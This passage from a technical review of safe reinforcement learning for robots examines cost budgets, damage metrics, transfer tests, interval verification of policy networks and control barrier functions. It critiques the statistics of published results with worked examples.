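The curriculum also beat the main experiment, in which PPOPID trained on level 3 for 500 million steps and earned 13.51 and 14.51. In Remedy Rush, the policy trained only on level 3 left more than a fifth of its budget unused, apparently because it learned to avoid items before it learned to tell good from bad. Starting in a lit room with fewer harmful items makes that distinction easier to learn. The paper mentions no changes to the clip value or learning rate between levels, so this comparison isolates the effect of the curriculum better than the one in the aquatic caves.

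Tomilin and colleagues chose these two tasks because PPOPID's results differed greatly between levels, so the gains may be larger than usual. In CRAX, a curriculum did not improve results when a simple robot had to reach goals among obstacles, but it helped every method tested except PPOPID when a robot arm had to reach past hazards. For the arm, starting from a policy trained without any safety limit worked worse, and all but one of the methods exceeded the limit.

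The HASARD paper cautions that a policy that excels in the game would be far from able to drive a car or assist a person at home. Most of the actions are discrete, like key presses, which removes much of the difficulty of precise control, and each task has only one safety constraint. Tomilin and colleagues present the benchmark as a low-compute setting for developing methods that learn from camera images, and they expect any learned behaviour to need substantial adaptation or further training before use in the real world.

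### What an average budget permits

In Collateral Damage, a policy can kill five bystanders a minute and still satisfy the safety budget. At level 3, PPOPID killed about one bystander for every three enemies it hit.

HASARD's published averages also don't show how harm is spread across episodes. Suppose one policy kills five bystanders in every episode, while another kills none in 95 episodes out of 100 and 100 in each of the other five. Both average five deaths per episode, but in its worst 5% of episodes the second policy averages 100, compared with five for the first. The better policy depends on the application. A company repairing scratched hulls might care only about the total, but for a ferry with passengers, a rare disaster is worse than regular light contact.

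Other constraints address this problem directly by limiting the probability of a violation or by applying at every time step. The CRAX paper mentions both kinds, but Tomilin and colleagues tested only limits on the average. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that train a network to assign each state its own multiplier. These methods make oscillation worse. The network can wrongly penalise safe places near a hazard, and later training can erase the penalty for places that are still dangerous.

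The strictest safety limit is a cost budget of zero. HASARD has a version of its tasks in which a violation ends the episode or brings a severe setback, such as losing all the weapons collected so far. PPOLag did almost nothing in five of the six tasks. In the cave descent, it learned to climb down and earned a reward of 194.4. The paper reports that it never fell, but its average cost was 0.65. Plain PPO jumped to its death, with an average cost of 10. If each fall has a cost of 10, PPOLag still fell in about one episode in fifteen. Tomilin and colleagues suggest gradually lowering the budget to zero during training, but did not test this.

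### Counting contacts or measuring damage

A limit on the worst episodes is useful only if the cost reflects how bad they are. A count of collisions treats a light scrape and a head-on crash as equal. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, built a graded alternative for household robots in simulation. Every object, including the robot, starts with 100 health points and loses some when force, temperature or contact with liquid exceeds what it can tolerate. For mechanical damage, the loss at each time step is

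$$d = \Lambda \max(F - F_0,\ 0)$$

where F is the load on the object, F₀ is the load it can bear and Λ sets how quickly it breaks. The load combines sudden impacts with sustained squeezing, and the designer can weight the two differently. If an egg can bear 10 newtons and loses 2 points for each newton above that, a touch of 8 newtons does no damage and one of 30 newtons removes 40 points. A collision counter would record one contact in each case.

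This measure exposed failures that ordinary success rates miss. Balaji and colleagues tested GR00T, a general-purpose robot model from NVIDIA, for 30 episodes per task. It opened a microwave door in 92% of episodes, but did so without damage in only 4%. It moved an object from a counter to a microwave in 20% of episodes, all without damage. But average health in that task was only 29 out of 100, so the harm must have come from failed attempts. A rate of safe successes does not distinguish harmful failures from harmless ones.

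Damage can also guide learning. Balaji and colleagues subtracted it from the reward and trained a robot from scratch to put down a plate. The robot completed the task safely in over 80% of episodes, compared with almost none when it learned from the task reward alone. They also used damage to filter human demonstrations, removing any in which an object lost more than 5 points, and trained policies on the rest. In 20 trials on a physical robot arm, observers judged that unsafe behaviour, such as spilling water on a laptop, fell from 75% to 15%.

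A graded damage measure requires someone to set tolerances for each object, and its formulas only approximate how things break. It may also depend more on the physics engine than a count does, because simulated contact forces are rough. The plate experiment still used a fixed, hand-chosen weight for damage, though damage could equally serve as the cost in a constrained method.

An average can still hide severe harm when the cost is graded. In HASARD's cave descent, longer falls take away more health, and the budget is 50 points per episode. PPO leaps straight to the bottom and loses about 476 points at level 1. A policy that climbed down unharmed in nine episodes and leapt in the tenth would average just under 48, within the budget.

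## Testing trained policies in unseen simulated conditions

Unlike the Doom tasks, a transfer test measures how a frozen policy performs in conditions it was not trained on. A simulator makes such tests cheap and lets researchers change one condition while holding the others constant, which is nearly impossible on open water.

### Changing one condition at a time

Tests in unseen conditions usually change the layout, the strength of the disturbances, the appearance of the scene or the moving obstacles. Which changes matter depends on the robot's sensors. New colours or lighting cannot affect the aquatic vehicles, which navigate by distance readings, but they may make a policy that relies on a camera perform worse.

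In UnrealZoo, Zhong and colleagues tested a policy that keeps a moving target in view. The policy had been trained while controlling a human character. They tested it with bystanders added to the scene and, separately, on a robot dog, which sees and moves differently. The table shows how often the policy kept up with the target for a whole episode, averaged over four scenes.

| Body | No bystanders | 4 bystanders | 10 bystanders |
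|---|---|---|---|
| Human character | 76% | 68% | 56% |
| Robot dog | 60% | 48% | 40% |

The result fell by 20 percentage points with ten bystanders, by 16 with the new body, and by 36 with both, to 40%. The combined test alone would not have shown which change caused the drop.

Small differences in such a table may be due to luck. If a policy's true success rate is p, its measured rate over n independent episodes has a standard error of

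$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If each rate in the table comes from 50 episodes, the number the paper gives, its standard error is 6 to 7 percentage points. The drop from 76% to 68% could easily be due to chance, but the drop from 76% to 56% probably is not.

Safety takes more episodes to establish, because a good policy collides less often than it succeeds. A policy that completes 50 episodes without a collision could still have a true collision rate of nearly 6%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 collision-free episodes. These episodes should also cover many different maps, since runs in one cave provide little evidence about how safe the policy is in another.

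### When success and collisions disagree

In *SidewalkBench*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) show why a transfer test should report success and collisions separately. They tested nine camera-based navigation models on a simulated delivery robot. Most of the models learned from recorded journeys rather than by trial and error. In one scenario a pedestrian stands in the middle of the sidewalk, and in another a pedestrian walks straight at the robot. The collision rates below count only collisions with pedestrians.

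| Model | Standing: success | Standing: collision | Approaching: success | Approaching: collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViNT | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| MIMIC | 31.4% | 67.2% | 2.6% | 96.6% |
| S2E | 63.0% | 22.8% | 43.8% | 45.6% |
| OpenPilot | 83.0% | 11.4% | 16.4% | 82.6% |

ViNT has the lowest collision rates because it rarely gets as far as the pedestrian. On straight sidewalks with no pedestrians, it covers about 15% of the route before it fails. The strong correlation that Liu and colleagues describe between high success and few pedestrian collisions mostly holds across scenarios, but not across models, since ViNT has the fewest collisions and almost no successes.

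Of the four models, OpenPilot performs best with a standing pedestrian, but it hits an approaching one in more than four out of five episodes. A test with only fixed obstacles would have ranked it above S2E and missed this weakness. The approaching pedestrian follows a script and does not step aside, which makes the test deliberately hard, so these rates do not predict how often the models would hit people in a street.

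Metrics that give partial credit can also hide failures. On crosswalks in computer-generated scenes, S2E completed 95.9% of the route on average but succeeded in only 63.2% of episodes. Many models failed to find the ramp at the far end.

### A scanned cave in Wales

The final test of the 2024 aquatic benchmark changes the layout. Corsi and colleagues recreated part of Porth yr Ogof, a cave in South Wales, from a 3D scan made with photogrammetry, which reconstructs a shape from overlapping photographs or video. They placed their trained underwater vehicle at random positions in the cave and counted how often it reached the end without a single collision. The vehicle had no map of the cave and had never trained there.

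The paper plots the success rate but doesn't state it in the text, and says only that the team ran the vehicle "multiple times". The introduction says that the vehicle could explore the entire cave without "catastrophic collisions", but that closer analysis showed limits to its safety and its ability to generalise. The conclusion repeats the claim of success and adds that the vehicle kept a safe distance from the walls, but omits the limits. The paper never defines a catastrophic collision, while the test counted every contact, so a vehicle that scraped a wall and carried on would fail the test and still fit the claim. The evidence suggests that the policy can get through a cave it has never seen, but not reliably.

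Random starting positions also make the task easier than a full trip through the cave. Suppose the risk of a collision is the same for every metre, and a vehicle that starts at the far end gets through half the time. One that starts halfway gets through 71% of the time. Averaged over starting points spread evenly along the cave, the success rate is

$$\int_0^1 0.5^{x}\,dx \approx 0.72$$

where x is the fraction of the cave still ahead. A reported 72% would thus correspond to 50% for the complete journey.

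Trip length has an even larger effect on sidewalks. On routes longer than 100 m, OpenPilot had the lowest failure rate of the nine models in SidewalkBench, at 0.68 failures per 100 m. If failures occur at random at that rate, a robot would complete about 90% of 15 m trips without a failure, but would fail about 14 times on a 2 km food delivery.

The cave test measures how the policy handles a new shape, but not stronger currents, because the vehicle had already trained in currents as strong as those planned for the evaluation.

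The scan makes the cave's shape more credible. It preserves narrow gaps and irregular walls that a designer might smooth away, and nobody drew it to resemble the training caves. But it doesn't record the water's flow, and the team chose the current's speed itself. According to Corsi and colleagues, frequent floods from the River Mellte shaped the cave, so the physical currents there presumably vary widely with the river's level. The scan also adds no silt, false echoes or motor delays. The test therefore has more realistic walls than the training caves, but the vehicle's motion is no more realistic. *Digital Twin–Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2025) goes further by using a 3D model of a test site to supervise a physical BlueROV2 vehicle.

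### A new map for every episode

The benchmark's surface task uses random maps rather than a single detailed cave, so the boat cannot succeed by memorising a route. A compass and GPS provide its heading and distance to the target, and a proximity sensor detects obstacles. Corsi and colleagues found that even in this easier task, PPO struggled to find a good policy, "especially from the safety perspective". They again plot the success rate without stating its value.

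This result suggests that training on many maps does not by itself make a policy safe. If the reward penalizes collisions too lightly, the boat can learn to make the same poor trade-off on every map. The surface experiment does not show how much the variety of maps helped, because the team did not compare it with training on a fixed set.

### How many training maps a policy needs

Xu and colleagues made that comparison for wheeled robots in 2022. They started with 300 obstacle courses, each a 4.5 m square filled with cylinders, and set aside 50 at random for testing. They trained policies on 5, 10, 50, 100 or 250 of the remaining courses, repeating the training three times for each number of courses.

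| Training courses | Success on the 50 unseen courses |
|---|---|
| 5 | 43% ± 3 |
| 10 | 54% ± 8 |
| 50 | 65% ± 4 |
| 100 | 72% ± 6 |
| 250 | 74% ± 2 |

The first 45 additional courses raised success by 22 points, while the last 150 raised it by 2, less than the variation between runs. Xu and colleagues conclude that the benefit levels off at about 100 courses.

The reported gap between success on the training courses and on unseen ones was about 56 percentage points with 5 training courses and 15 with 100. Adding these gaps to the test scores gives training success of about 99% and 87%, respectively. The gap therefore shrank by 41 points, with 29 coming from better results on unseen courses and 12 from worse results on the training courses. A policy that fails equally often on both has no gap, so a small gap alone doesn't show that a policy transfers well.

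A collision penalty improved success on unseen courses as much as extra training courses did. With 50 training courses, an ordinary policy and one trained with a separate collision penalty both succeeded in about 90% of training episodes. On unseen courses, the ordinary policy succeeded in 65% of episodes and the penalized policy in 74%, the same as an ordinary policy trained on 250 courses. Xu and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages the policy from relying on quirks of the training courses. Failed episodes also lasted longer with the penalty, averaging 16 seconds instead of 8, which suggests that the robot collided later or less often.

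A conventional planner succeeded in only 43% of episodes, but its failed episodes lasted 89 seconds, probably because it tended to run out of time instead of crashing. For a fragile or dangerous robot, running out of time may be better than crashing.

### Variety in richer scenes

The courses in that study differ in little besides the positions of the cylinders, so 100 of them may cover most of the variety. Scenes from game engines can differ in many more ways. Zhong and colleagues trained target-following policies on recordings from one, two or eight UnrealZoo environments. Each set of recordings contained 100,000 steps, so policies trained on more environments had fewer steps from each. They tested the policies in 16 unseen environments, four each from interiors, palaces, wild landscapes and modern settings.

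Success generally rose with the number of training environments in all four categories, and the policy trained in eight environments improved markedly in the wild landscapes. Interiors and palaces remained harder because the target and the robot had to move through more complicated spaces. The paper shows these scores only in a chart, and eight environments are too few to show where success would level off.

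The experiment changed both the number and the kind of environments. The single-environment policy learned in an abstract room of geometric shapes with random patterns, and the other two sets added environments to that room. Some of the gain may therefore come from seeing any realistic scenes at all. Comparing the policy from the abstract room with one trained in a single realistic environment would help to separate the two effects.

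*SIMWORLD STUDIO* (2026) describes a way to produce far more scenes. An AI coding agent writes programs that build streets and city districts in Unreal Engine 5, checks the results for overlapping or floating objects, and turns each scene into a navigation task. The robots in these scenes choose their actions with language models and improve by storing lessons from past episodes, whereas a PPO policy improves by changing its weights.

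To measure the value of variety, the team increased the number of training scenes from 1 to 30 while holding the total at 200 episodes, which left fewer than seven episodes per scene. Success on unseen tasks still rose by 5.5 points for the largest model, Qwen3.5-27B. Because the amount of practice stayed the same, this is good evidence that variety itself helps. The gain is modest, but so was the overall benefit of training. In the platform's main test of 329 held-out episodes, memory raised the same model's success from 20.2% to 26.8% when the target was a point and from 22.6% to 31.6% when it was an object.

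Liu and colleagues found a larger effect from data collected on physical sidewalks. They retrained OpenPilot on recordings of people steering robots remotely through several cities, and tested it on long simulated routes. The failure rate was 7.57 per 100 m after training on 10 hours of recordings, 2.59 after 100 hours, 1.80 after 300 and 0.68 after 1,000, and showed no sign of levelling off. ViNT was originally trained on data from many kinds of places, and retraining it on 300 hours of sidewalk data cut its failures from 25.24 to 1.24 per 100 m. More hours of recordings provide both more practice and more variety, so these results don't show which of the two reduced the failures.

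### Unseen maps from a familiar generator

New maps may contain only the kinds of obstacles a policy has already seen. Xu and colleagues drew their training and test courses from the same set of 300, all produced by one program that fills a grid with cylinders. The test measures how well a policy handles other courses from that program, but provides no evidence about long walls, thin posts or anything else the program never makes. The aquatic surface task has the same limit, however many maps it generates. A policy can struggle with obstacles unlike those in training, as when Larsen and colleagues' ship, trained among obstacles hundreds of metres wide, had trouble with small Norwegian islands.

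A stronger test uses maps from another source. *SIMWORLD STUDIO* also tested its agents on a separate benchmark, SimWorld-MMNav, where training raised the smallest model's success rate by 12 points. This benchmark may not be fully independent, since its name suggests a link to SimWorld, the software library that supplied the platform's scenery. The two tests still gave very different scores, so a success rate means little without a description of the test. An untrained 9-billion-parameter model reached 0.4% of point targets in the platform's held-out episodes but had a 50% success rate on SimWorld-MMNav.

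SidewalkBench allows a more direct comparison because it includes both generated and scanned scenes. Its generator joins straight sections, curves and intersections into areas of 2 km by 2 km, and adds textures and obstacles. For the scanned scenes, Liu and colleagues recorded 11 physical locations with a laser scanner and four cameras. The table shows how often the four models trained on sidewalk data succeeded on short routes without pedestrians.

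| Model | Curves, generated | Curves, scanned | Crosswalks, generated | Crosswalks, scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 43.6% | 30.0% | 76.8% | 94.0% |
| S2E | 33.4% | 54.0% | 63.2% | 44.0% |
| FlowPilot | 55.4% | 46.0% | 71.8% | 90.0% |
| OpenPilot | 71.4% | 82.0% | 95.2% | 92.0% |

Liu and colleagues report a strong correlation between results in generated and scanned scenes. This holds at a coarse level, since models trained on sidewalks generally beat general-purpose models in both. The ranking of individual models is less stable. For example, MIMIC beats S2E on generated curves but loses to it on scanned ones. On long routes, most models failed less often in scanned scenes, but they collided more while leaving the sidewalk less. A total failure count would hide the increase in collisions, which is the most important change for safety.

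The scanned results rest on only ten routes of each type. On the straight routes, three models scored exactly 90% in all five repetitions, so the paper reports a standard deviation of zero. That figure measures only the variation between repetitions of the same ten routes. Nine successes on ten independently chosen routes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 55% to nearly 100%.

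### Choosing a design on the test maps

Even on maps from an independent source, the chosen design's score tends to be too high if researchers use those maps to choose between designs. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a policy, all with a true success rate of 70%, and tests each in 50 episodes. The measured rates will vary by chance, and the highest will be about 82% on average. If the team publishes that score, it will overstate the policy's success rate by about 12 points, even though the policy never trained on the test maps.

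To avoid choosing settings on the test maps, researchers usually divide the maps into three sets. They train on the first, choose settings on the second and test on the third only once, after fixing the design. Xu and colleagues describe two sets and do not say which courses they used to find the best weight for the collision cost. If they used the test courses, the 9-point advantage on unseen courses is probably somewhat too high.

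Corsi and colleagues tested their penalty for closeness to walls in the hardest of their test caves, then adopted it for the final policy. The improvement in that cave is therefore weaker evidence about new caves than it seems. Porth yr Ogof is a better test, provided the team settled the design before testing there, as the order of the paper suggests.

Benchmarks can also gradually become less useful as developers train for the weaknesses they expose. Liu and colleagues picked the two pedestrian scenarios with the lowest scores, in which people cross the robot's path at a crosswalk or a person signals it to stop. They used a planner to generate correct responses in simulation and trained FlowPilot on them. Its simulated success rose from 13.6% to 69.0% at the crosswalk and from zero to 49.0% with the stop signal. The scenarios then no longer measured how the model handles behaviour it has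 not practised. The team therefore tested it on a physical robot, where success rose from zero to 40% at the crosswalk and from zero to 50% with the signal. Liu and colleagues caution that these physical trials were small.

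## Finding and correcting unsafe decisions in a trained policy

A simulated test shows what a policy does only in the situations that arise during the test. A boat may finish hundreds of episodes without meeting a combination of sensor readings that makes it steer into a rock. Analysing the network directly can also find such decisions, because its weights determine its output for any input. The possible inputs are too numerous to try one by one, so interval analysis passes a whole range of them through the network at once.

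### Interval analysis by hand

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) explains its method with a tiny network that steers a drone away from an intruding aircraft. The inputs are the intruder's distance x, between 4 and 6, and its angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. One neuron computes 2x + 3y, another computes x + y, and the steering angle is the first result minus the second. The rule to check is that the steering angle never exceeds 20.

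The first neuron's output lies between 2 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 11 and 2 × 6 + 3 × 5 = 27, and the second's lies between 5 and 11. The steering angle therefore lies between 11 − 11 = 0 and 27 − 5 = 22. This range does not prove the rule, but an angle of 22 is impossible because it would require x = 6 and y = 5 in the first neuron and x = 4 and y = 1 in the second, and both neurons receive the same inputs. The true range is 6 to 16, because the network simplifies to x + 2y.

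Splitting the range of y in half tightens the result.

| Range of y | First neuron | Second neuron | Steering angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 11 to 27 | 5 to 11 | 0 to 22 |
| 1 to 3 | 11 to 21 | 5 to 9 | 2 to 16 |
| 3 to 5 | 17 to 27 | 7 to 11 | 6 to 20 |

Neither half exceeds 20, so the rule holds for the whole range. Splitting x instead would give an upper limit of 21, which is too high to prove the rule, so Wang and colleagues' program splits the input that influences the output most. Where it can, it also carries formulas such as 2x + 3y through the network instead of numbers, which in this example gives the exact range. The calculated range always contains the true one, so the method never proves a false rule, though it may fail to prove some true ones.

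### Three rules for the surface drone

Marchesini and colleagues adapted this method to the 2021 drone. They split the inputs into small pieces and judge each piece separately. The network either obeys the rule throughout the piece, breaks it throughout, or gives an unclear result, in which case the program splits the piece again. Adding up the sizes of the pieces that break the rule gives the *violation rate*. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, define it as

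$$\text{VR} = \frac{|\{x \in X : \text{the network breaks the rule at } x\}|}{|X|}$$

where X is the region of inputs that the rule covers and the bars denote its size. A conventional verifier reports only whether any violation exists, so it cannot distinguish a network with one tiny flaw from one that fails across half the region.

The drone has to follow three rules, wherever its target is:

- If an obstacle is near on the left, go straight or turn right.
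- If an obstacle is near on the right, go straight or turn left.
- If obstacles are near on both sides, go straight.

"Near" at the sides means a reading below 0.24 on the sensor's scale of 0 to 1. The team chose this value so that a boat at top speed could still turn away from a fixed obstacle. As written, the first rule applies only when all of the leftmost beams, about a third of the total, give "near" readings, so it covers a bank or a large rock beside the boat but not a post that only one beam detects.

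The table shows the average violation rate, in percent, for the most successful models from the three best training seeds.

| Rule | PER, seed 1 | PER, seed 2 | PER, seed 3 | PEPPO, seed 1 | PEPPO, seed 2 | PEPPO, seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle on the left | 9.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Obstacle on the right | 3.0 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Obstacles on both sides | 7.1 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 3.1 |

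All these models had among the highest success rates, but the PER models from seed 1 broke the first rule in 9.3% of its region, while those from seed 3 never broke it. A high success rate therefore did not predict compliance. The table covers only the best models, so it does not show whether policies that succeed less often also break the rules more.

The two algorithms' rates are not strictly comparable. Going straight satisfies the first rule for PER. For PEPPO, the rule's formula requires the left motor to run faster than the right by a minimum amount, so going straight counts as a violation even though the rule as worded allows it.

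Memory is a more serious complication. The network has a recurrent layer, so the drone's action also depends on what it sensed earlier. The rules set ranges only for the current inputs, and the paper does not say what the check assumes about the memory. A network with a violation rate of zero might still break the rule if its recent history differs from what the check assumed. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists policies with memory as an open problem and says that most existing methods treat the policy as memoryless.

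### Checking each decision against a list

Marchesini and colleagues also propose using the analysis while the boat is moving. It produces a list of all the small input regions in which the network breaks a rule. At each decision, a program would search the list for a region containing the current observation and block the action if it finds one. The search always took less than 0.09 seconds on their computer, which fits within the 0.1 seconds between the boat's decisions.

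That leaves little time to spare. The network takes about 0.017 seconds per action, so a search at the limit followed by the network's calculation would take 0.107 seconds. Running the two in parallel would solve this, since both need only the observation. The list also has to include any pieces that remained unclear when the splitting stopped, or the check could miss some violations. The paper reports no trial of the check on a moving boat, simulated or physical.

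### Why the violation rate is not a probability

Marchesini and colleagues describe the violation rate as an "upper bound" on the real probability that the drone breaks a rule. If the program counts unclear pieces as violations, the rate is an upper bound on the share of the input region where the network breaks the rule. But it bounds the probability only if every input in the region is equally likely. The 2023 definition is more precise because it describes the rate as a probability for inputs drawn uniformly at random.

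A boat's readings are far from uniform. Suppose the first rule covers six beams on the left and the boat is passing a straight bank. Two readings give the bank's distance and angle, which determine the other four readings. If roughness in the bank lets each of those four vary over a tenth of its permitted range, straight banks fill at most 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, of the region. A policy that turned left into every straight bank but obeyed the rule everywhere else would therefore have a violation rate of at most 0.01%, even though on a canal it would break the rule every time the bank was near on its left.

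Conversely, a policy could break the rule for many combinations of readings in the region without ever breaking it on the water, because most of those combinations are jagged ones that no real shoreline produces.

In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured how far the two figures can differ. In a simple grid world, where breaking a rule means moving into an obstacle, their policies each made about 120,000 moves without a collision, yet their violation rates were between 0.05% and 0.09%. If 0.05% had been the chance of a bad move, each policy should have had about 60 collisions, or about six if only a tenth of its moves were made beside an obstacle.

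The next experiment tested simulated wheeled robots that navigate without a map. The table shows the results for three policies trained with PPO and one trained with TD3. The last column shows the results when each robot started close to inputs at which its own network broke a rule.

| Policy | Violation rate | Collisions, ordinary starts | Collisions, starts near violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, seed 0 | 1.4% | 2% | 23% |
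| PPO, seed 3 | 2.1% | 1% | 20% |
| PPO, seed 4 | 0.8% | 1% | 19% |
| TD3, seed 0 | 6.5% | 2% | 34% |

The policy with the lowest violation rate in the table collided 19 times as often when it started near its weak spots. A site whose layout repeatedly leads the robot to such inputs could therefore be much more dangerous than the violation rate or the ordinary collision rate suggests.

These weak spots depended on the policy, not just on the difficulty of the location. When Corsi and colleagues started four other policies near the first policy's violating inputs, those policies collided in only 1 to 3% of episodes. The unsafe regions also moved during training, even between versions of a policy saved 20 episodes apart. An analysis therefore applies only to the exact network it examined and must be repeated after any further training.

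### Safe decisions that end in a collision

A policy can follow a rule at every step and still hit an obstacle. Suppose a rock face is 2 m to the boat's left, and a current pushes the boat towards it at 0.3 m per second. The policy steers straight ahead, as the first rule allows. The boat hits the rock after 6.7 seconds and about 67 permitted decisions.

Interval analysis examines only the network, so it does not account for how the water affects the drone. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that the technique does not require knowledge of the task's dynamics. This makes it easy to apply, but someone has to translate "do not collide" into rules about single decisions. Marchesini and colleagues say they cannot formally guarantee the drone's safety in every situation, and aim only to check that its decisions are rational given what it senses.

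Other methods track the policy and its surroundings over many steps, but they need a model of how the robot moves. According to the 2026 survey, their estimates also become more conservative as the number of steps increases, and the computation grows quickly.

### Mapping unsafe regions by sampling

Exact analysis is slow even for single decisions. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) checked three rules for a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. Exact analysis took about 157 seconds and gave an average violation rate of 76.53% for partly trained policies. Estimating the rate from 10,000 random inputs took 0.06 seconds and gave 76.17%.

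Estimating the violation rate is fast enough to do during training, so the team subtracted the estimate from the reward. In an unfamiliar simulated arena, policies trained this way reached an average of 7.7 goals at a cost of 17.9, compared with 6.4 goals at a cost of 25.5 for policies trained with a fixed penalty for each collision.

Random sampling estimates how much of a region is unsafe but doesn't locate the unsafe parts. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for finding them, called *probabilistic enumeration*. The method starts with a box containing all the inputs that a rule covers and tests the network at 3,500 random points in it. It labels the box safe if the network obeys the rule at every point, and unsafe if the network breaks the rule at every point. If the results are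 mixed, it cuts the box in half and tests each half the same way, stopping when the boxes reach a minimum size.

The safe label can be wrong, but the probability of a serious error is small. Suppose more than 0.5% of a box is unsafe. The chance that 3,500 random points all miss the unsafe part is less than

$$0.995^{3500} \approx 0.000000024$$

or about 1 in 40 million. Even with 10,000 boxes, the chance of making this mistake at least once is no more than about 1 in 4,000. The guarantee still allows up to 0.5% of every "safe" box to be unsafe.

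In one test, on a navigation network with 22 inputs, the method took about a minute to find 545 safe boxes covering 64.7% of the region. The true safe share, estimated from a million random samples, was 67.6%, so the boxes missed about three percentage points. On a network with two inputs, the method found 78.5% of the region safe in 0.4 seconds, while an exact count took nearly four hours and found 79.1%.

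*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) presents a successor, RF-ProVe, designed to describe the regions more compactly and handle more inputs. In the comparison that the 2026 survey reproduces, RF-ProVe covered 90% of the target region on the hardest task in 66 seconds, while the older method covered 85% in 260 seconds. RF-ProVe was slower on two of the three easier tasks.

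### Building a control barrier function

In their 2025 work on control barrier functions, Marzari and colleagues built a layer that corrects a policy's actions. During training, they recorded the observations and actions that led to collisions. After training, they wrote a rule for each case, covering similar observations, and used enumeration to find where the trained network would break that rule. They then removed those unsafe regions from the set of states the robot may enter.

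Enumeration should be cautious, because treating a safe state as unsafe does less harm than treating an unsafe state as safe. But the paper defines the safe set as everything left after removing the regions found to be unsafe. Read literally, this definition includes the small mixed boxes that the program never resolved. Removing them too would make the method more cautious.

A *control barrier function* h keeps the robot inside the safe set while it moves. It is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For an obstacle at distance D and a required safe distance d, the function is

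$$h = D^2 - d^2$$

The correction layer allows an action only if

$$\frac{dh}{dt} + \alpha h \ge 0$$

where α is a positive constant, in the simplest case. Far from the obstacle, h is large, so the robot may approach quickly. As h shrinks, the permitted approach speed shrinks too, and at the boundary it is zero. For a robot driving straight at an obstacle at speed v, dh/dt is −2Dv, so the condition becomes

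$$v \le \frac{\alpha\,(D^2 - d^2)}{2D}$$

The table shows the effect for a policy that always requests 0.2 m per second, with d set to 0.5 m and α to 1 per second.

| Distance to obstacle | Highest permitted speed | Speed after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.38 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.17 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.09 m/s | 0.09 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

At each decision, an optimisation program finds the smallest change to the policy's requested speed and rate of turn that satisfies the condition. If the policy's action already satisfies it, the program changes nothing. A second controller then uses equations for how the robot moves to calculate the motor commands that will produce the corrected speeds.

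Two of the published formulas seem implausible as written. One sets d, the required distance, to the larger of a fixed minimum and the squared distance between the robot and the centre of an unsafe region, so d would grow as the robot moved away from the region. The other, the condition for the TurtleBot3, includes a term for turning, but under the paper's equations of motion, turning on the spot does not change the robot's position and so cannot change h. The software may differ from the formulas, but anyone relying on the guarantee would need to check the code.

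### Tests in Unity and on a physical robot

Marzari and colleagues trained policies in two Unity scenes, one with a TurtleBot3 among fixed indoor obstacles and the other with an aquatic drone in disturbed water. They used ordinary PPO, PPO with a small collision penalty, and PPOLag with a cost limit of zero, then ran the trained policies with and without the correction layer. The table gives the results for the aquatic drone, from their overview of the project.

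| Policy | Success alone | Success with layer | Collisions alone | Collisions with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 84.2% | 87.0% | 11.22% | 0% |
| PPO with penalty | 89.7% | 96.7% | 0.007% | 0% |
| PPOLag | 84.0% | 94.0% | 0.001% | 0% |

With ordinary PPO, the layer removed all the collisions, but success rose by only about 3 points. Assuming no episode counted as both an arrival and a collision, the share that ended in neither rose from about 5% to 13%. The layer apparently turned many collisions into trips that never reached the target. PPOLag hardly ever collided, but it did get stuck. The layer helped it move again, and that share fell from 16% to 6%. Marzari and colleagues stress that the layer does not teach navigation, so whether a freed robot reaches its target depends on the policy.

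The physical trial used the three best PPOLag policies on a TurtleBot3. The robot succeeded in 72.7% of runs and collided in 24.9% without the layer, but with the layer it succeeded in every run without colliding.

The paper says these are averages from ten trajectories, but not whether that means ten in total or ten for each policy. Neither reading fits the numbers exactly, since a whole number of successes out of 10 or 30 cannot give 72.7%. The number of runs makes a large difference to what the perfect score shows. If a robot completes n independent runs without a collision, the highest true collision rate compatible with that result, at the 95% confidence level, is

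$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs without a collision | Highest compatible collision rate | Chance of no collisions at a true rate of 24.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 5.7% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.02% |

The result would be just barely compatible with the layer having no effect if it came from ten runs. With 30 runs, the layer almost certainly helped, but the corrected robot might still collide in nearly one run in ten.

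The experiments do not show how much the enumeration contributed. A simpler barrier function that only kept the robot a fixed distance from every detected obstacle might also have prevented the collisions. Testing the layer with and without the enumerated regions would isolate the enumeration's effect, but the paper compares only the full layer with no layer.

### What the guarantee assumes

A barrier function guarantees safety only for the robot and surroundings that its equations describe. According to the 2026 survey, such methods move the burden of verification elsewhere and add modelling assumptions.

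The first assumption is that the robot detects the obstacle and measures its distance correctly. The policy receives 15 distance readings around the full circle, each averaged over a cone of about 24 degrees. Suppose a post 0.5 m away fills a quarter of one cone, and the background is 3 m away. The average is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 3, or about 2.4 m. If the barrier function uses the same averages, it will place the post nearly 2 m too far away and let the robot drive into it. The layer also uses an estimate of the robot's position, so errors in that estimate shift the boundary too.

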